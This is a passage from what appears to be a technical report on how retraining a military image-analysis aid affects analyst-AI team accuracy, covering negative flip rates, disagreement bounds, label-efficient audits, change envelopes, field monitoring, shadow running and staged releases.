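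Some operators will test a new model on their own. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes users who tested an AI on easy moves before deciding how much to leave to it. Others kept relying on the AI after it made odd choices because they thought it might have insight they lacked. Telling operators that a new model is more accurate could encourage them to keep relying on it in the same way.

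Militaries already learn from exercises through after-action reviews, in which a team goes over what happened and why. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes a tool for applying this method to people working with an AI. The paper outlines a test in which pairs build houses in the game Minecraft over three rounds, with or without the tool, but reports no results. Neither this paper nor the experiments above measured whether retraining operators restores a team's performance after an update.

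### Would trained crews adapt faster?

None of these studies tested military crews, and none scored trained professionals' work before and after replacing the model they were using. The study of ten Civil War researchers comes closest, but it did not score their work.

There are good reasons to expect professionals to adapt faster than the workers in Bansal's game. Those workers couldn't judge the objects for themselves because the right answers were random, whereas an image analyst knows what a truck looks like and may spot an absurd answer immediately. Analysts also talk to each other, so a whole shift can learn what one person discovers about shipping containers.

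However, crews may have to overcome habits formed over months rather than 75 rounds, and they get far less feedback. In the experiments by Bansal, Biswas and Dhuliawala, participants learned the truth after every decision, even when they had accepted the AI's answer. In the night-image example, the analyst accepts the AI's answers on all the daylight images and never learns that 40 of them are wrong.

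Spot checks would be of limited help to her unless someone told her the right answers. If she examined 20 random daylight images, the model would be wrong on about one. At 90% accuracy, she would wrongly disagree with it about twice, so most of the disagreements would be her own mistakes, and she could easily conclude that the model was fine. Without the right answers, an analyst would therefore probably recover more slowly than the players in Bansal's game, even if she is better at the job.

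A convincing test would start with analysts who had used the old version for months. Half would switch to the new version, the rest would keep the old one, and both groups would review the same images, whose contents the testers knew. The analysts would get only the feedback they get in service. Testers would score every shift, with a separate score for images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If nearly all the analysts who switched matched the other group within two or three shifts, and this held for several different updates, that would be strong evidence that crews adapt quickly.

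The speed of recovery matters because the next update may arrive before the current one has produced a net reduction in errors. In the best case in the first table, the team eventually makes 15 errors per 1,000 images instead of 20. If it reviews 1,000 images a shift and its errors fall steadily from 60 on the first shift after the update to 15 on the tenth, it makes 375 errors over those ten shifts, where the old pairing would have made 200. At a saving of 5 errors a shift, it needs another 35 shifts to make up the difference. A programme that updated the model every 30 shifts would never make it up, unless the old model had been getting worse in the meantime.

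## Can algorithm-level tests show that the team is unaffected?

An update disturbs a team mostly by changing what appears on the operator's screen. Testers can measure much of that change without operators by comparing the old and new models' outputs on the same stored images. This is much quicker than a team trial, so programmes have good reason to want to use it instead. But whether it can replace a trial depends on how operators react to the changed outputs, and a test of the model alone can't measure that.

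### Counting the answers that change

The *negative flip rate* is the share of inputs that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The *disagreement rate* is the share on which the two models give different outputs, regardless of which is right.

In the night-image example, the retrained model corrects 90 of the old model's 100 errors and makes 40 new ones in daylight. The 1,000 images divide as follows:

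| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 10 |

- negative flip rate: 40 / 1,000 = 4%
- disagreement rate: (40 + 90) / 1,000 = 13%

The only possible answers here are vehicle and no vehicle, so one of the models must be right whenever they disagree. But an aid that names the type of vehicle could call a truck a tank before the update and a bus after it. Both answers are wrong, so this is a disagreement but not a negative flip.

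Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by all inputs, which gives 4% (40 / 1,000). *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the inputs that the old model got right, which gives 4.4% (40 / 900). This equals 1 minus the compatibility score. If the old model had been right only half the time, the second figure would be double the first, so any limit on negative flips has to specify the denominator.

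Average accuracy hides flips because it changes only by the difference between gains and losses. In the example, it rises by 5 points because the update corrects errors on 9% of images and introduces errors on 4%. A new model could make the same gain by correcting 50 errors and adding none, or by correcting all 100 of the old model's errors and adding 50 new ones.

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong without changing the accuracy.

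*Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) reports a similar effect in vision-language models that give a shortlist of possible labels for each image. In five tests, adding new labels to the model's options affected decisions about the old labels on 60–67% of images. But the share of shortlists that contained the right label changed little.

Testers need correct labels to count negative flips but not to count disagreements. They can therefore measure disagreement on a large set of recent field images before anyone has labeled the vehicles in them.

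### Training that avoids negative flips

Yan and colleagues use the term *positive-congruent training* for any method that lowers both a model's error rate and its negative flip rate. They tried a penalty of the same form as Bansal and colleagues' dissonance penalty, which gives extra weight to the examples that the old model got right. Their penalty helped slightly on ImageNet, but it raised the negative flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07% on a collection of wildlife photographs.

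Their own method, *focal distillation*, trains the new model both to give the right answers and to imitate the old model's raw scores. In their main setting, imitation counts six times as much on examples that the old model got right as on the rest. The table shows the results of training the same design twice on ImageNet.

| Method | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
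| Extra weight on the old model's right answers | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 16 models averaged together, before and after the update | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the flips with a small loss of accuracy. Averaging 16 models did better but takes about 16 times the computing power, which may not be available to an aid running on a laptop or drone.

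Negative flips were harder to reduce when the update added new categories. With an old model trained on 500 categories and a new one trained on 1,000, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate on the original 500 from 8.05% to only 7.07%.

Monthly retraining usually keeps the model's design and adds data, which allows a simpler remedy. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start from the old weights, retrain on the old and new data together, and then take a weighted average of the old and new weights:

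final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

A larger α keeps more of the old model's behaviour and gives up more of the improvement. In tests on short requests to voice assistants, banking queries and news articles, the method cut negative flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the new model's accuracy. In all but one of the experiments, some value of α above zero reduced flips without lowering accuracy.

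A programme can also reject some of the new answers and keep the old ones. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) considers how to update stored predictions, such as photo tags, when nobody knows which are right. One of its rules replaces a stored answer only if the new answer is more likely to be right by a factor greater than the harm of a new error divided by the benefit of a correction.

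If the errors of the two models in the night-image example were independent, then wherever their answers differ, the new one would be about 2.1 times as likely to be right as the old one ((0.95 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.90)). The rule would accept every change if a new error did twice as much harm as a correction did good, and none if it did ten times as much. In the second case the analyst's habits stay safe, but the programme gives up all 90 corrections. Träuble and colleagues argue that users resent new errors more than they value corrections, though they didn't test this on users.

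Like the dissonance penalty, these methods do not account for where the remaining flips occur. At focal distillation's rate of 2.35%, about 24 images in 1,000 would still flip. If all 24 were daylight images that the analyst accepts unchecked, her team would make 44 errors instead of 20.

### The best case for skipping the trial

A comparison of the two models can set a limit on how much worse the team can get, under the strong assumption that an operator's response to a case depends only on the case and the output the aid shows for it. This argument is original to this report.

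1. Where the two models give the same output, the operator sees the same thing and responds in the same way, so the team's result doesn't change.
2. The team's result can therefore change only where the outputs differ.
3. Even if the team goes from right to wrong on every one of those cases, its error rate rises by no more than their share of the total.

In short:

change in team error ≤ disagreement rate

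The bound also holds for operators whose responses vary from day to day, as long as the probability of each response depends only on the case and the output. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proves the equivalent bound for a model on its own: replacing the model can't change the error rate by more than the rate at which the two versions disagree.

In the night-image example, the bound is 13 points, but the team loses only 4. The bound is loose because the analyst ignores the model at night, so the 90 corrections don't affect her decisions. If testers count only the images on which she relies on the model, 40 disagreements remain, or 4%, which equals the team's loss. Testers who know the analysts' habits can therefore set a much tighter bound than testers who have only the two models.

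For small changes, the bound is useful even without that knowledge. If rebuilding the code alters one output in 1,000, the team's error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a trial with 20 analysts would probably be too small to detect that. For larger changes, testers should compare the disagreement rate with the team's error rate, not the model's. If a team errs on 2% of images, a 1% disagreement rate could raise its error rate to as much as 3%.

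Testers must estimate the disagreement rate from a sample. If they compare the models on 149 randomly chosen images and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. That calculation is valid only if testers check the results once. An automated pipeline that rechecks after every few images and stops as soon as the result looks good will pass too many bad updates.

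Usama and Qadir (2026) simulated this in *Where Did the Update Go?*, using a standard statistical bound and a 2% limit on disagreements. When they checked the bound every five samples, they wrongly passed 33% of the updates whose true disagreement rate was exactly 2%, instead of the intended 5%. Methods designed for continuous checking avoid this problem but need more data. Even with no disagreements, one of their tests needs 172 samples to pass an update, and a more flexible one needs 451.

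### How operators break the bound

The assumption fails if a changed output on one image affects what the operator does with others. Suppose an update makes the model wrong on 20 of the 800 daylight images and leaves its other 980 answers unchanged. If the analyst works as before, she accepts the 20 new errors and the team's accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, as the bound allows. But if she notices a few absurd mistakes, stops trusting the model and checks every image by hand, the team's accuracy falls to 90%, which is her accuracy without the model.

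| Situation | Outputs that changed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old habits | None | 98% |
| 20 daylight answers spoiled, old habits | 2% | 96% |
| 20 daylight answers spoiled, analyst checks everything | 2% | 90% |
| Same model, but a notice calls it improved and the analyst checks nothing | None | 90% |

In the third row, the team loses 8 points although only 2% of the outputs changed. Most of the new errors are on images where the model's correct answer did not change. In the last row, the disagreement rate is zero, so the bound would imply no change, but the analyst now accepts the model's 100 errors at night.

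Both reactions are extreme, and an analyst might never notice 20 errors in 1,000 images, but milder versions are plausible. In the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, five confident mistakes made people bet less on later answers that were just as good as before.

An update can add to an analyst's workload and so cause errors on images where the model's output didn't change, even if she trusts the model as much as before. For example, a new model might report vehicles in ten more daylight images, each of which unit rules require her to compare with older pictures. If each comparison takes as long as judging ten night images, she runs out of time and accepts the model's answers on 100 night images that she would otherwise have judged herself. If the model gets 50 of those wrong and she would have got 10 wrong, the team makes 40 more errors, although only ten of the model's outputs changed.

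Operators also respond to more than a system's answer. The vehicle aid scores every object, and retraining will slightly change nearly every score, even where the flags stay the same. If analysts can see the scores, one who accepts anything above 0.90 will treat a truck differently when its score drops from 0.91 to 0.89.

Balachandran extends the model-level result to scores, but only for measures of error that change gradually as the score changes. People who use cut-offs can change their decisions abruptly after a small change in score. Testers could count any change in a score as a disagreement, but then the disagreement rate for a retrained model would be close to 100% and the bound would be useless.

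An update can also affect the team by changing the aid's speed or explanations, even if its answers stay the same. If the new version takes eight seconds per image instead of one, busy analysts may stop waiting for it, but a comparison of stored answers would show no difference. If the aid draws a box around the feature it relied on, the new version may still correctly answer "vehicle" but box a shadow, and an analyst who sees that may reject the correct answer.

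The bound also applies only to images like those in the test. Usama and Qadir show that if some kind of input is up to *w* times as common in the field as in the test, the share of changed answers can be up to *w* times as large. Suppose snow scenes make up 1% of the stored images, and the update changes the answer on all of them and nothing else. The measured disagreement rate would be 1%, but in a winter campaign where 30% of images show snow, it would be 30%. If the test contains no snow scenes, it puts no limit on how many answers change on them.

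If a developer tries four candidate versions on the same test images and releases the one that disagrees least, its low disagreement may be due to chance. Usama and Qadir therefore require stronger evidence for each candidate, and fresh data if earlier release decisions depended on the same test set. This is another reason for testers to keep adding images that developers never see.

### Labelling only the disagreements

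Balachandran, an independent researcher, built a procedure called DISCERN to decide whether an update has made a model less accurate. It runs both versions on the same unlabelled inputs. If they disagree so rarely that accuracy can't have dropped by more than a set tolerance, it passes the update without any labels. Otherwise, people label a sample of the inputs on which the versions disagree, since the rest don't affect the difference in accuracy.

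He tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models, replaying more than 14,000 streams of data. Most were classifiers of text, documents or images, and 70 were small language models. With a tolerance of 1 point:

- 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels.
- Where a harmless update changed more than 1% of the answers, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random.
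- In the main tests, it caught 651 of 660 updates that cost at least 2 points of accuracy, and it raised no false alarms on harmless ones.

The share that needed no labels would probably be lower for a fully retrained model. In most of Balachandran's pairs, only the final layer of the classifier changed, and retraining that layer from a different random start altered almost no answers. Yan and colleagues found 10.4% disagreement when the whole network differed. Balachandran's language-model pairs, which were retrained more extensively, disagreed on up to 31% of inputs.

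His results also show why the disagreement rate is a poor measure of harm. Some harmless updates changed up to 5% of the answers. Training on data with 30% of the labels corrupted changed a median of only 1.5% of the answers, but lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points.

With DISCERN, testers of the vehicle aid would have to label at most the 130 images on which the models disagree, instead of all 1,000. They would find 90 corrections and 40 new errors. With enough images, they would correctly conclude that the update improves the model's accuracy, and they would pass it. But the same update takes the team from 98% to 94%.

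DISCERN is more useful if testers first divide the images into groups, because it can then test each group separately. In daylight, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 95%, which should raise an alarm. In a test with 72 audits, Balachandran's version for groups found 89% of the groups in which he had made the model worse, with three false alarms. Testers have to choose the groups in advance, and the ones that matter here are the kinds of image that analysts accept without checking.

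DISCERN's guarantee also requires testers to choose what to label before they know the outcome. If a unit sends in only the images on which the new version failed, the sample will exaggerate the harm. Such complaints still help testers find faults, but testers have to keep them out of the estimate.

### Predicting which answers will go wrong

If a programme could predict negative flips without labels, it could warn analysts about those images or send them to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for a way to predict such flips in six pairs of older and newer language models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote short programs. For each pair, they tested whether measures such as the shift in the model's probabilities predicted flips better than the new model's own confidence.

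No measure worked best on every type of task. Confidence did best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions added most on harder mathematics and code. Combining several measures rarely beat the best single one.

Confidence also did much worse under realistic conditions. On one large multiple-choice test, it scored 0.82–0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at picking out negative flips among questions that the old model got right. In the field, nobody knows which questions the old model got right, and across all questions the score fell to 0.59–0.63. This is probably because the new model also has low confidence on many questions that the old model got wrong.

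Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight produced a clear net gain of 1.8 points, or about three of the 164 programming problems in the test. They also chose the signals after seeing the results. For the vehicle aid, such a fallback would also leave analysts working with a mixture of two models whose combined error boundary they had never learned.

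Predicting which answers an update will change is easier than predicting whether they will get worse. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) recommends training a second model on a resampled copy of the data and checking where it disagrees with the original. On eight datasets, this predicted which answers would flip after retraining better than a single model's own uncertainty did. Usama and Qadir based their forecasts on a short pilot run of the planned update, and these scored 0.85–0.96 in seven of eight cases. Forecasts based on a description of the update's purpose, or on how closely an input resembled the new training data, scored 0.42–0.58, which is close to guessing.

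An engineer's assurance that retraining on snow scenes will affect only snow scenes is therefore weak evidence. Once the new model exists, testers can run both versions and see what changed, so they don't need a forecast. A forecast is most useful before training finishes, when a programme has to decide whether to reserve analysts for the release.

### Declaring in advance what may change

Usama and Qadir's main proposal is the *declared change envelope*. Before training an update, the developer commits to the kinds of input on which the model's decisions may change, and publishes a digital fingerprint of that commitment so that nobody can alter it later. Testers then run the old and new versions and measure *leakage*, the share of inputs outside the envelope on which the decision changed. Measuring leakage doesn't require labels, so testers can use it to check a predetermined change plan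 without them.

Suppose the vehicle aid's developer declares that an update will affect only night images. The update in the example changes 90 of the 200 night answers, as intended, and 40 of the 800 daylight answers, so leakage is 5%. The analyst judges the night images herself, so only the 40 daylight changes can mislead her. Leakage counts exactly those changes here because the declared envelope happens to match her habits.

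Real updates changed many decisions outside their declared scope. Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them mainly on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. When updates were meant to improve medical or legal answers, or to apply a new filing rule, only about 7–36% of the decisions they changed were within that scope.

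One medical update changed 22.1% of the answers to medical questions and 9.9% of the answers to other questions. Of the non-medical answers, 7.7% switched between right and wrong. An ordinary regression test would still have looked reassuring, because accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points.

The filing rule shows how a narrow change can spread. Under the rule, the model had to classify science and technology news as business news. In the training questions, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C, and the model partly learned to prefer C. Of the answers that changed outside the news questions, 82–84% moved to option C. Shuffling the options during training reduced the leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on one model.

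The most effective remedy was *anchored training*. Developers give the model unlabelled questions in the same format as those it will receive in use, and penalise it for departing from the old model's answers. For the medical update, this cut leakage from 9.9% to between 1.4% and 3.3%, depending on the strength of the penalty.

No update trained in the usual way with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, could be shown to leak less than 5%. With anchoring, Usama and Qadir could certify most updates at that level using a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled samples. The results largely held on questions they had set aside until the end. One model lost part of its small medical gain with anchoring, and anchoring usually failed to reach the 5% level for another model family.

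A 5% limit is loose for a team that is already good. In the night-image example, errors on 5% of the daylight images could add 40 to the team's total, tripling it from 20 to 60. Small amounts of leakage also accumulate. After four ordinary updates in a row, 19% of one model's decisions outside all the declared scopes differed from the original, compared with 4.3% after four anchored updates.

An average can also hide serious damage to one group of inputs. One anchored update that edited facts leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the answers to questions about similar facts. If analysts rely on the vehicle aid to find missile launchers, which may be one object in 10,000, testers should set a separate limit for launchers and collect enough pictures of them to check it.

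The method fails for open-ended chat. When Usama and Qadir reran an unchanged model with its inputs grouped differently, small rounding differences changed the substance of 11–21% of its replies, as judged by another language model. With that much variation between runs of the same model, they couldn't certify any update. The commercial models on GenAI.mil and in Maven can write free text, so a programme could use this method only where it restricts the model to a fixed set of answers, such as a list of categories for sorting reports.

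Preprints from 2026 by Balachandran, Sheng and Lu, and Usama and Qadir show how well testers can find out what an update changes in a model. None tested operators or military systems, so they provide no evidence on how a crew responds to an update.

### Which results should bring in the analysts

An update that changes neither what analysts see nor how long they wait is not a material change and needs no team trial. When some outputs have changed, passing a regression test lets a programme conclude only that, if the analysts keep their habits, the team's error rate will rise by no more than the rate at which the old and new versions disagree on the images where analysts rely on the model. The programme can act on that conclusion if this limit is small and it has reason to think the habits will hold.

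The acceptable share of changed answers depends on how many extra errors the programme will tolerate. Suppose the team makes 20 errors per 1,000 images and the programme will tolerate 25. Changed answers on images that analysts accept unchecked must then stay below 0.5% of all images. If testers find none in 598 randomly chosen images, they can be 95% confident that the share is below this limit (0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). The retrained model in the example has 4%, eight times the limit, so it should be tested with the analysts however much its accuracy has improved.

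| What the comparison shows | What should follow for the vehicle aid |
|---|---|
| Identical outputs, display and speed | Release without a team trial |
| Changes only on images that analysts judge for themselves | Release with a notice, after checking that analysts still judge those images |
| Changes on images that analysts accept unchecked, within the margin and scattered | Release, and show analysts the new errors |
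| New errors concentrated in one kind of image that analysts accept unchecked | Session with analysts, even if the total is within the margin |
| Changes on accepted images above the margin | Team trial |
| Same flags but different scores, order, explanations or delays | Session with analysts |
| Test images that lack the season, region or sensor in use | Collect suitable images and repeat the comparison |
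| Free text with no fixed set of answers | Team trial, because the bound doesn't apply |

The third row is the riskiest, because it relies on the analysts not overreacting to a few new errors. Random team trials of updates in this row, like those proposed for updates rated low risk, would show whether the team's losses stay within the bound. After ten trials without a breach, the share of updates that break the bound could still be as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) at 95% confidence. After 30 trials without a breach, that upper limit would be below 10%, provided that later updates resemble the ones in the trials.

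## Can field monitoring catch a worse team in time?

Comparing the old and new models on stored images can't show whether analysts will keep their habits after an update. If a programme releases the update without a trial, it has to find out through field monitoring before the next update. Monitoring can reveal a large fall in the team's accuracy within days, but it will usually miss a small one, mainly because programmes seldom learn which decisions were right.

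### What a system in use can record

The Pentagon's AI manual requires a monitoring plan, but most of the available records describe the model or the operator, not how well they do together. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists override rates, response times, alert volume, safety events and changes in input data among the things hospitals should track. For the vehicle aid, the equivalents would be these:

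| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and override rates | How often analysts follow the model | Who was right when they disagreed, and whether analysts looked before agreeing |
| Decision times | Analysts hurrying, or hesitating over answers they used to accept | Whether faster work comes from skill or neglect |
| Flags per shift | A sudden change in the model's output and the analysts' workload | Whether the extra flags are right |
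| Input drift | Snow, a new sensor or a new region | Whether the team copes with it |
| Incident reports | Serious failures that somebody recognised | Failures that nobody noticed |

A steady acceptance rate of 97% could mean that the model is very good and the analyst checks every answer, or that the analyst has stopped checking and overrides only absurd answers. Decision times help to distinguish the two, since nobody can search a large image in two seconds, but an experienced analyst who does check may also be quick.

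The acceptance rate can even rise while the team gets worse, so a manager who saw only that rate could think the update had gone well. In the night-image example, the analyst accepts the model's answers on 800 daylight images and judges 200 night images herself. If her errors at night are independent of the model's, she overrides the old model on 100 images (100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) and the new one on 28 (10 × 0.9 + 190 × 0.1). Her acceptance rate rises from 90% to 97.2%, while the team's accuracy falls from 98% to 94%.

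Data on how often users accept an AI's output in the field are also patchy. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) followed a commercial AI that read breast X-rays from 112 medical facilities in Moscow. Radiologists agreed with it in 79.2% of 8,406 responses, which Vasilev and colleagues call promising. But the responses came from 33 volunteers and equalled only about 1.4% of the roughly 593,000 examinations. The study also recorded no clinical outcomes, so we can't tell whether the radiologists or the AI were right in the other 20.8%.

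*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Only four of the algorithms have a log of whether radiologists accept, reject or send back the output. Even that log misses some use, because a radiologist can act on a result without pressing a button. A surge in the log for one algorithm came from a new user who had been clicking on the wrong results.

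Incident reports depend on someone noticing a fault, but people in the face-recognition experiment described earlier did no better than chance at recognising a change of model. Such reports are also likely to be insufficient because users of medical devices file so few of them, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Asking operators directly introduces a different bias. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning from workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that people would ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

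The Pentagon has no ready-made measure to fill the gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as not yet comprehensive or mature. It also excludes decision aids that take no physical action, such as the vehicle aid.

### Learning which decisions were right

To score the team, someone has to establish what was really in the image (the *ground truth*). Rao and colleagues cite research that describes these ground-truth labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. All three problems are likely to be worse in war than in a hospital.

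If a report leads to a strike, assessing the damage may take days, and by then the programme may have replaced the model that produced the report. Observers may never confirm what was there if smoke, rubble or enemy troops keep them away.

Field records show whether an analyst was right for only some of her decisions, and those decisions are a biased sample. When she reports a vehicle, another unit may check and find a tractor, and the records then show her error. When she dismisses a flag, usually nobody checks, so a truck she wrongly dismissed never enters the records.

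Breast screening shows how much a score can change when later outcomes are counted. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The AI detected 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found at the time. When the researchers used 39 months of follow-up to add cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, the figure fell to 54.1%. The first human reader detected 43.7% on that fuller count. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible in the original images, but without the follow-up nobody would have known how many there were.

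Testers can correct the bias by choosing at random which cases get a second look. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays* proposes that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI has classified as normal. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers reviewed every case that the AI had flagged but the human readers had dismissed. That rule catches some misses, but it excludes cases that both the AI and the readers passed. A similar rule for the vehicle aid would miss all 40 new daylight errors, because the analyst agrees with the model on every one. A random sample therefore has to include images on which the analyst and the model agreed.

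Even complete peacetime records may be a poor guide to how a team will perform in war. In peacetime, nobody is seriously trying to hide trucks from the aid, analysts have more time for each image, and a mistake rarely kills anyone. When fighting starts, the model's inputs, the analysts' workload and their willingness to overrule the model may all change in the same week. The data links that send back monitoring records may also fail then.

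### How many verified decisions it takes

Suppose a programme can verify some decisions and wants to know whether the team does worse with the new version than with the old. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of verified decisions it needs for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the team's accuracy with the old and new versions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the versions are equally good, a programme will wrongly report a difference in one comparison in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the programme will miss a real fall of the stated size one time in five.

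For a fall from 98% to 94%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016, or about 370. The table converts the results into days for a unit that makes 1,000 decisions a day.

| Team's accuracy | Verified decisions per version | Days if the unit verifies one in ten | Days if it verifies one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 94% | 370 | 4 | 37 |
| 98% to 96% | 1,100 | 11 | 110 |
| 98% to 97% | 3,800 | 38 | 380 |

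A fall to 97% increases errors by half, but a unit that verifies one decision in ten needs 38,000 decisions to detect it. If the programme updates the model every month, the next version will arrive before the unit detects the fall. The unit can detect the fall to 94% within a 30-day month only if it verifies at least 1.2% of its decisions, or about 12 a day.

These times are also estimates of *t*, the number of days before someone notices a bad update, in the earlier comparison between testing first and fielding immediately. That comparison assumed 14 days, which is realistic here only if the fall is about two points or more and one decision in ten is verified.

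Pooling decisions from many units shortens the wait, but somebody still has to verify them. If carefully checking one decision takes five minutes, checking 3,800 takes about 317 hours, or a month's work for two people. Monitoring is harder for systems that make few decisions. A headquarters that approves 50 strikes a month and learns the truth about one in ten would need more than six years to collect 370 verified decisions.

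The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, although an analyst tends to repeat the same mistakes. If each analyst supplies 50 verified decisions and the correlation between any two of them is 0.05, the standard correction multiplies the required sample by 3.45 (1 + 49 × 0.05), from 370 to about 1,300. If a programme makes this comparison after each of 12 updates in a year, and none of them changes the team's performance, it still has about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm that the team has got worse (1 − 0.975¹²).

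Kelly and colleagues faced the same sample-size problem. They estimate that measuring a screening AI's accuracy in one group of patients to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their two months of monitoring at two services produced 9,266 examinations and 73 cancers across all groups.

A programme can make fewer checks by focusing on the decisions the update is most likely to have spoiled. Testers can find these by keeping the old model running in the background and seeing where its answers differ from the new model's. In the night-image example, for every 1,000 images, the analyst accepts 40 daylight answers that differ from the old model's, and all 40 are wrong. Rechecking 20 of them would expose the fault on the first day. However, this method won't find mistakes on images where the model's answer stayed the same, such as those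 an analyst makes because she has lost trust in the model or run out of time.

The calculation used earlier for a sample with no disagreements also applies to rare disasters. If a system has made *n* decisions without a disaster, the highest disaster rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3,000 strikes without a hit on friendly troops, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 strikes without such a hit.

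With monthly updates, the count restarts with each version unless the programme can argue that the old record still applies. At 300 strikes a month, a month without errors rules out only error rates above 1%.

### Running the new model out of sight

In *shadow running*, also called silent evaluation, the new model works on live data but nobody acts on its answers:

1. The system sends each incoming image to both the old model and the new one.
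2. Analysts see only the old model's answers, and the system stores the new model's.
3. Testers compare the two for differences in flags, speed and failures, and for accuracy wherever the truth becomes known.
4. They adjust, reject or release the new model.

This catches faults that tests on stored images may miss, such as missing inputs, a new type of sensor or an unmanageable number of alerts. Kelly and colleagues used it at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. After about two weeks, they found that the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They did not yet know which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy.

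The AI still ranked cases by risk as well as before, but its threshold was wrong. The researchers had set it on data from around 2016, and both the scanners and the human readers' habits had changed since then. They made the threshold stricter, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. The human readers' recall rate was 4.7% at both services. The AI's fell to 6.7% at one service, which met the target, and to 10% at the other, which missed it.

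The same fault in the vehicle aid would have given analysts far too many flags, and a shadow run would have revealed it before they saw any. Two weeks were enough because the gap was large and the researchers could count recalls without waiting for diagnoses. A count like this wouldn't reveal an update that raised the same number of flags but on the wrong objects.

Shadow running can't show how operators will respond to a new model, because they never see its output and make all their decisions in response to the old one. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* presents this as a safety advantage, since radiologists can't defer too readily to answers they don't see, but it also prevents testers from finding out whether radiologists would do so if they saw them. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, only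 a study that shows clinicians the output can establish whether it changes what they do.

In the night-image example, a shadow run would correctly show that the new model is 95% accurate and disagrees with the old one on 13% of images, but not that the team will score 94%. Kelly and colleagues left the effect on radiologists' decisions to a companion study by Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of published work, reports that hospitals' methods for shadow runs vary widely and that there is no formal guidance.

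### Releasing in stages

A *staged release* gives the new version to a few users first:

1. The programme picks some units at random to receive the new version, while the others keep the old one.
2. Testers verify the same share of decisions in both groups over the same weeks.
3. If the new group does no worse by a margin set in advance, more units switch.
4. If it does worse, the programme stops and restores the old version.

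When a tenth of the force gets the update first, its analysts respond to the new output, so comparing them with the rest measures how well analysts and the model perform together. Because both groups work in the same season against the same enemy, a change in the weather is less likely to be mistaken for a fault in the model. A bad update also harms fewer units. But the comparison still needs the same number of verified decisions, and collecting them from a tenth of the force takes longer. Neighbouring units may also disagree about the same image while they use different versions.

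The Mayo Clinic releases its algorithms in a similar order. It first runs a limited rollout to check that images reach the algorithm and are processed fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then try the algorithm in their normal work, and full release usually starts at one site. Volunteers may be keener or more careful than their colleagues, so the military version should choose units at random.

### Planting known cases

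*Seeded test cases* avoid the wait for ground truth, because testers plant images whose contents they already know:

1. Testers collect images with confirmed contents, including some that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.
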